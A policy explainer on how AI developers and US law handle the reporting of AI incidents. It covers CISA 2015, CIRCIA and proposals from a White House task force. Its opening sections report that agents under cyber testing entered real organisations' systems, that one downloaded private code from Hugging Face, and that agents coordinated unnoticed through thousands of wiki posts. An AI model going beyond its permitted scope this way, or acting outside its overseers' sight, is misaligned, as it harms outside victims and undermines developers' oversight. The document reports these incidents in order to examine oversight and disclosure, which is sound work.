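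### AI agents that got out during tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that they downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, but did not know whose agents were responsible, according to *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI identified itself five days later.

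OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems. The models had instructions to attack a fictional target and, at least at first, treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Meta disclosed a similar case the following week.

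| Developer | When it happened | Who discovered it | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11 to 13 July 2026 | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion; OpenAI detected its agents' activity on 19 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic, three cases | The earliest in April 2026 | Anthropic, on 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January 2026 | Anthropic, after its first search missed it | 9 September |
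| Meta | Meta gave no date | Irregular, a company that tests models for Meta | 5 August |

Anthropic contacted the victims three days after finding the first three cases and published its account three days later. Nearly all of the delay came before anyone had noticed the cases, so a legal deadline, which usually starts when a company learns of an incident, would have changed little. Anthropic accepts that watching the test records as they came in would have helped it find the problem sooner. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a fourth case that had gone unnoticed for more than seven months. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million records and found no others.

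Governments could not have relied on the victims either. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations in its first announcement, and neither had detected anything. Hugging Face detected its intruder but could not tell the authorities which company to call.

If anyone had spotted the mistake in Irregular's test setup in April and told the other companies, they could have checked their own tests months earlier. Irregular also ran the tests in which Anthropic's first three cases occurred, and the mistake had left the test machines connected to the internet. On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed a second incident, in which its models attacked a real website that shared a name with a fictional target. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that, according to a person familiar with the matter, this happened in the same Irregular test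 as Anthropic's cases.

Outsiders have also found incidents that developers had not announced. On 4 September a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had left about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki, where they shared answers to a research task. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own and said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting this kind of behaviour. It promised to publish a framework. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that a disclosure framework would not be enough, because companies can't disclose what they can't see.

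The UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 evaluations, as Eastern Eye's *After Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta says its AI hacked another company's system* reports, and published the result within weeks. Because the government ran these tests itself, it did not have to wait for a company to report them. But a government can observe only the tests it runs, and developers run far more of their own.

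The incidents probably fell outside California's 15-day reporting rule, which covers a loss of control over a model only if someone is hurt.

### What the task force wants from developers

The Super Intelligence Force, Trump's AI task force, discussed the problem at its first meeting on 15 October. According to the White House account carried by NDTV, the task force will develop ways for AI companies to give the government early warnings of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of this work, described progress on national reporting standards at a meeting on 12 November.

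Two days after the task force first met, its chairman, Jay Clayton, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He said the task force was considering mandatory reporting. As an example, he described how Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations fix their systems and to prevent a repeat.

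The standards will have to define what developers must report. "Jailbreaks" could cover anything from prompting a rude joke to unlocking instructions for making a pathogen, and officials could not read a report on every one. A narrow definition could miss incidents that do not look like security breaches, such as the posts on an obscure wiki that showed agents could coordinate without anyone at OpenAI noticing. The standards could ask for immediate notice when an agent enters someone else's system and a periodic summary of lesser problems.

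### The 2015 sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 makes it legally safer for companies to share information about hackers. If a power company sees traffic from a suspicious internet address and wants to warn its competitors and the government, its lawyers may worry that monitoring the traffic breaks wiretapping law, that talking to competitors breaks antitrust law, or that a journalist could obtain the warning through a public records request. The law removes most of these worries. It also lets the government use the information only for cybersecurity purposes, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025).

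Sharing threat information is voluntary. The law shields a company from lawsuits over sharing it, but not over the poor security that let a hacker in. It covers only cyber threats, so it does not protect an AI company that warns officials about someone trying to make a pathogen.

Congress originally set the law to expire after ten years and has since renewed it for only months at a time. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November until 30 January 2026. After another lapse of a few days, Congress extended it to 30 September 2026. The latest extension runs until 11 December 2026.

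MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) describes the main attempt at a longer renewal, a section of the House's annual defence bill that would extend the law until 2035. The Senate had not begun debating its own defence bill by early November because Democrats had blocked it in July over Iran and the size of the budget. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the committee responsible for the sharing law, has also held up renewal because he wants it to address free speech concerns. Industry groups told House leaders in July that a lapse would put Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, "fundamentally at risk".

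People disagree about how much the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) achieves. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, credits it with persuading companies to share information they once would have withheld. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) cites the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into American telecommunications networks. Companies and the FBI worked together, and officials shared what they learned with 80 other countries. But Wiley Rein is a law firm whose clients benefit from the law's protection, and its example does not show that the companies would have stayed silent without the law.

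The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) describes a "stark mismatch" between Washington's enthusiasm for the law and its results. It criticises the automated system that CISA, the cyber-defence agency, set up under the law to exchange threat data. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the amount of data shared through the system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Much of the sharing now happens elsewhere, including in industry groups, so the system's decline does not mean that companies have stopped sharing data.

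The US law on sharing threat data lapsed in late 2025, and Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that this seems to have had a limited effect on sharing. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the law's protection, which it did. They might be more cautious if they thought the law had ended permanently.

### The 2022 reporting law

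Congress took a firmer approach in March 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. Once its rule takes effect, infrastructure operators will have to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA is to use the reports to help victims, look for patterns and warn others, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026).

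More than four years after the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law, nobody has to report anything under it. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, then missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and its own targets of May and September 2026. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House budget office on 1 October for its last major review. National Law Review expects it to take effect in early 2027.

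Some companies already have reporting duties under other rules, as Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* explains. The table lists these duties alongside the two laws and the task force's plan.

| Route | Who reports | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 sharing law | Any company that chooses to | None | Expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it |
| 2022 reporting law | About 316,000 organisations, by CISA's estimate | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Rule under final review |
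| Defence contract clause | Defence contractors, to the Pentagon | 72 hours | In force |
| Securities rule | Companies with publicly traded shares, to investors | 4 business days after the company decides the incident matters to investors | In force |
| Task force protocols | AI developers | Not set | In preparation |

The 2022 law will still leave some attacks on small operators unreported. The 2024 proposal exempts most small businesses, and for drinking water it covers only systems that serve more than 3,300 people, which excludes most American water systems. The exemption makes sense for systems that have nobody to file a report, but it could keep the government from noticing attackers who test their methods on small towns first. After its staff cuts, CISA may also struggle to read all the reports.

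Even with the 2022 law, officials may not learn how much AI is contributing to attacks. A water company can describe which computers stopped working, but it often cannot tell whether the attacker wrote the code or had a chatbot do it. The chatbot's developer may have that evidence in its records, but the law does not require developers to report what their customers do to other people's systems.

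### From a warning of consequences to an offer of relief

On 12 November the task force asked federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, and possibly longer. Bloomberg's account of the meeting, summarised in Arabic in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relies on an unnamed administration official. The official said that the agencies' existing standards for taking action might be out of date and could discourage companies from sharing important information. A month earlier, the task force had told developers to report and fix security incidents or face unspecified consequences.

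Accounts differ on who would receive liability relief. The official in Bloomberg's report spoke of encouraging AI companies to report. A Reuters report carried by CNA describes options to help infrastructure operators disclose attacks and weaknesses "without fear of legal consequences". Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that the task force wants regulators to hold back from punishing companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. If the relief is only for victims, the October warning to developers still stands, and officials are treating the two groups differently. If it also covers developers, the administration has softened its position considerably.

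The relief is limited in either case. The task force can ask federal agencies to hold back, but its request would not stop customers or states from suing. Twelve months may also be too short for incidents that take a long time to find, as Anthropic's January case did, unless the protection depends on when the incident happened rather than when the company reported it.

Offering relief to companies overwhelmed by AI also raises the difficulty of proving that AI was involved. Investigators could not establish whether AI helped the hackers who attacked French supermarket refrigerators. A company that had kept a factory-set password would have reason to blame AI, and a regulator might struggle to disprove the claim. Officials could avoid this problem by offering the same protection to any victim that reports promptly and had taken basic precautions, whether or not AI was involved.

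### Rewarding reports and punishing silence

Suppose Larch, the fictional developer, discovers in March that one of its agents entered a hospital supplier's computers in January. The supplier has not noticed. If the law only punishes companies for failing to report, Larch has to weigh the certain consequences of admitting the break-in against the chance that someone will find out, and it might decide to say nothing. It might also stop looking for old incidents, since it cannot report what it does not know about. Anthropic found its four cases because it looked for them.

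If the law only rewards reporting, Larch has less to fear from coming forward, and officials can warn other developers sooner. But officials give up some of their power to punish carelessness. They have to make the reward depend on prompt reporting, because companies have no reason to report if they get the relief anyway. Even with a reward, a company that expects to lose customers if they learn of the incident would have little reason to report unless officials also kept the report confidential.

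Under the 2022 law, regulators may not use a company's own report as the basis for punishing it. If a company doesn't report, CISA can subpoena the information and go to court if the company refuses, as Infosecurity Magazine notes. CISA may share what it learns from a subpoena with regulators and prosecutors, so a company gets better treatment by reporting than by waiting for CISA to ask. Congress could apply the same approach to AI developers and also require them to monitor their own tests, so that they don't benefit from not knowing about problems.

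American aviation has used this approach for longer. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration began asking pilots to report safety problems, but pilots were wary of reporting to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names before sharing what it learns, and pilots must report a mistake within ten days to be spared a penalty. NASA has since received about two million reports. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must report accidents immediately to a separate investigator. Because pilots choose what to send, the reports can reveal hazards but not how common they are.

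A confidential reporting system for AI, like the one NASA runs for aviation, would need to be run by a body that cannot punish the companies reporting to it. The task force is a poor candidate because its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue those companies. CAISI, the government's model tester, has no power to punish and already works with developers' engineers, so it would suit the role better if Congress gave it more staff and protected its independence. Only lesser failures should be reported confidentially. When an AI agent breaks into a real company, reporting should be mandatory, as it is for airline accidents, because the victim needs to know at once.

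### Warnings about people who misuse AI for biology

A developer may also notice a customer who seems to be trying to make a pathogen. In the United States, the natural place to report this is the FBI, which has a weapons of mass destruction coordinator in each field office. No federal law appears to require AI companies to make such a report. OpenAI has said it may notify law enforcement in egregious cases, but the company decides which cases are egregious.

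Federal privacy law restricts what communications providers can tell the government about their customers' messages, with an exception for emergencies that involve a danger of death or serious injury. To the extent that this law applies to chatbots, a company may report an imminent attack, but it is harder for the company to decide whether to report a customer who has asked worrying questions over several months.

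In a case unrelated to biology, OpenAI banned a Canadian user over violent content in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because it judged that the account did not meet its threshold for a referral. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Nobody can know whether a warning would have prevented the killings, but a private company decided under its own rule not to send one.

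A legal duty to report could also produce many false alarms. American banks, which can be penalized for not reporting suspicious transactions, filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year. If the law required companies to report everyone who evades a safeguard, the FBI would spend much of its time on people like the working scientists whom Anthropic caught, and some researchers might move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. A narrower duty could apply only when a customer seeks help with a dangerous agent and gives some sign of wanting to hurt people.

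In its June settlement with the Commerce Department, Anthropic promised to report malicious activity. This is the closest any company comes to a reporting obligation, and it applies only to Anthropic.

The new federal policy on synthetic DNA will go further for suppliers by requiring screeners to report flagged orders to the authorities. If an AI company banned a customer who then ordered part of a toxin gene, the FBI would hear about the order, but no rule would require the AI company to report the ban to the FBI. Without knowing about the ban, agents might close the case as an ordinary research purchase.
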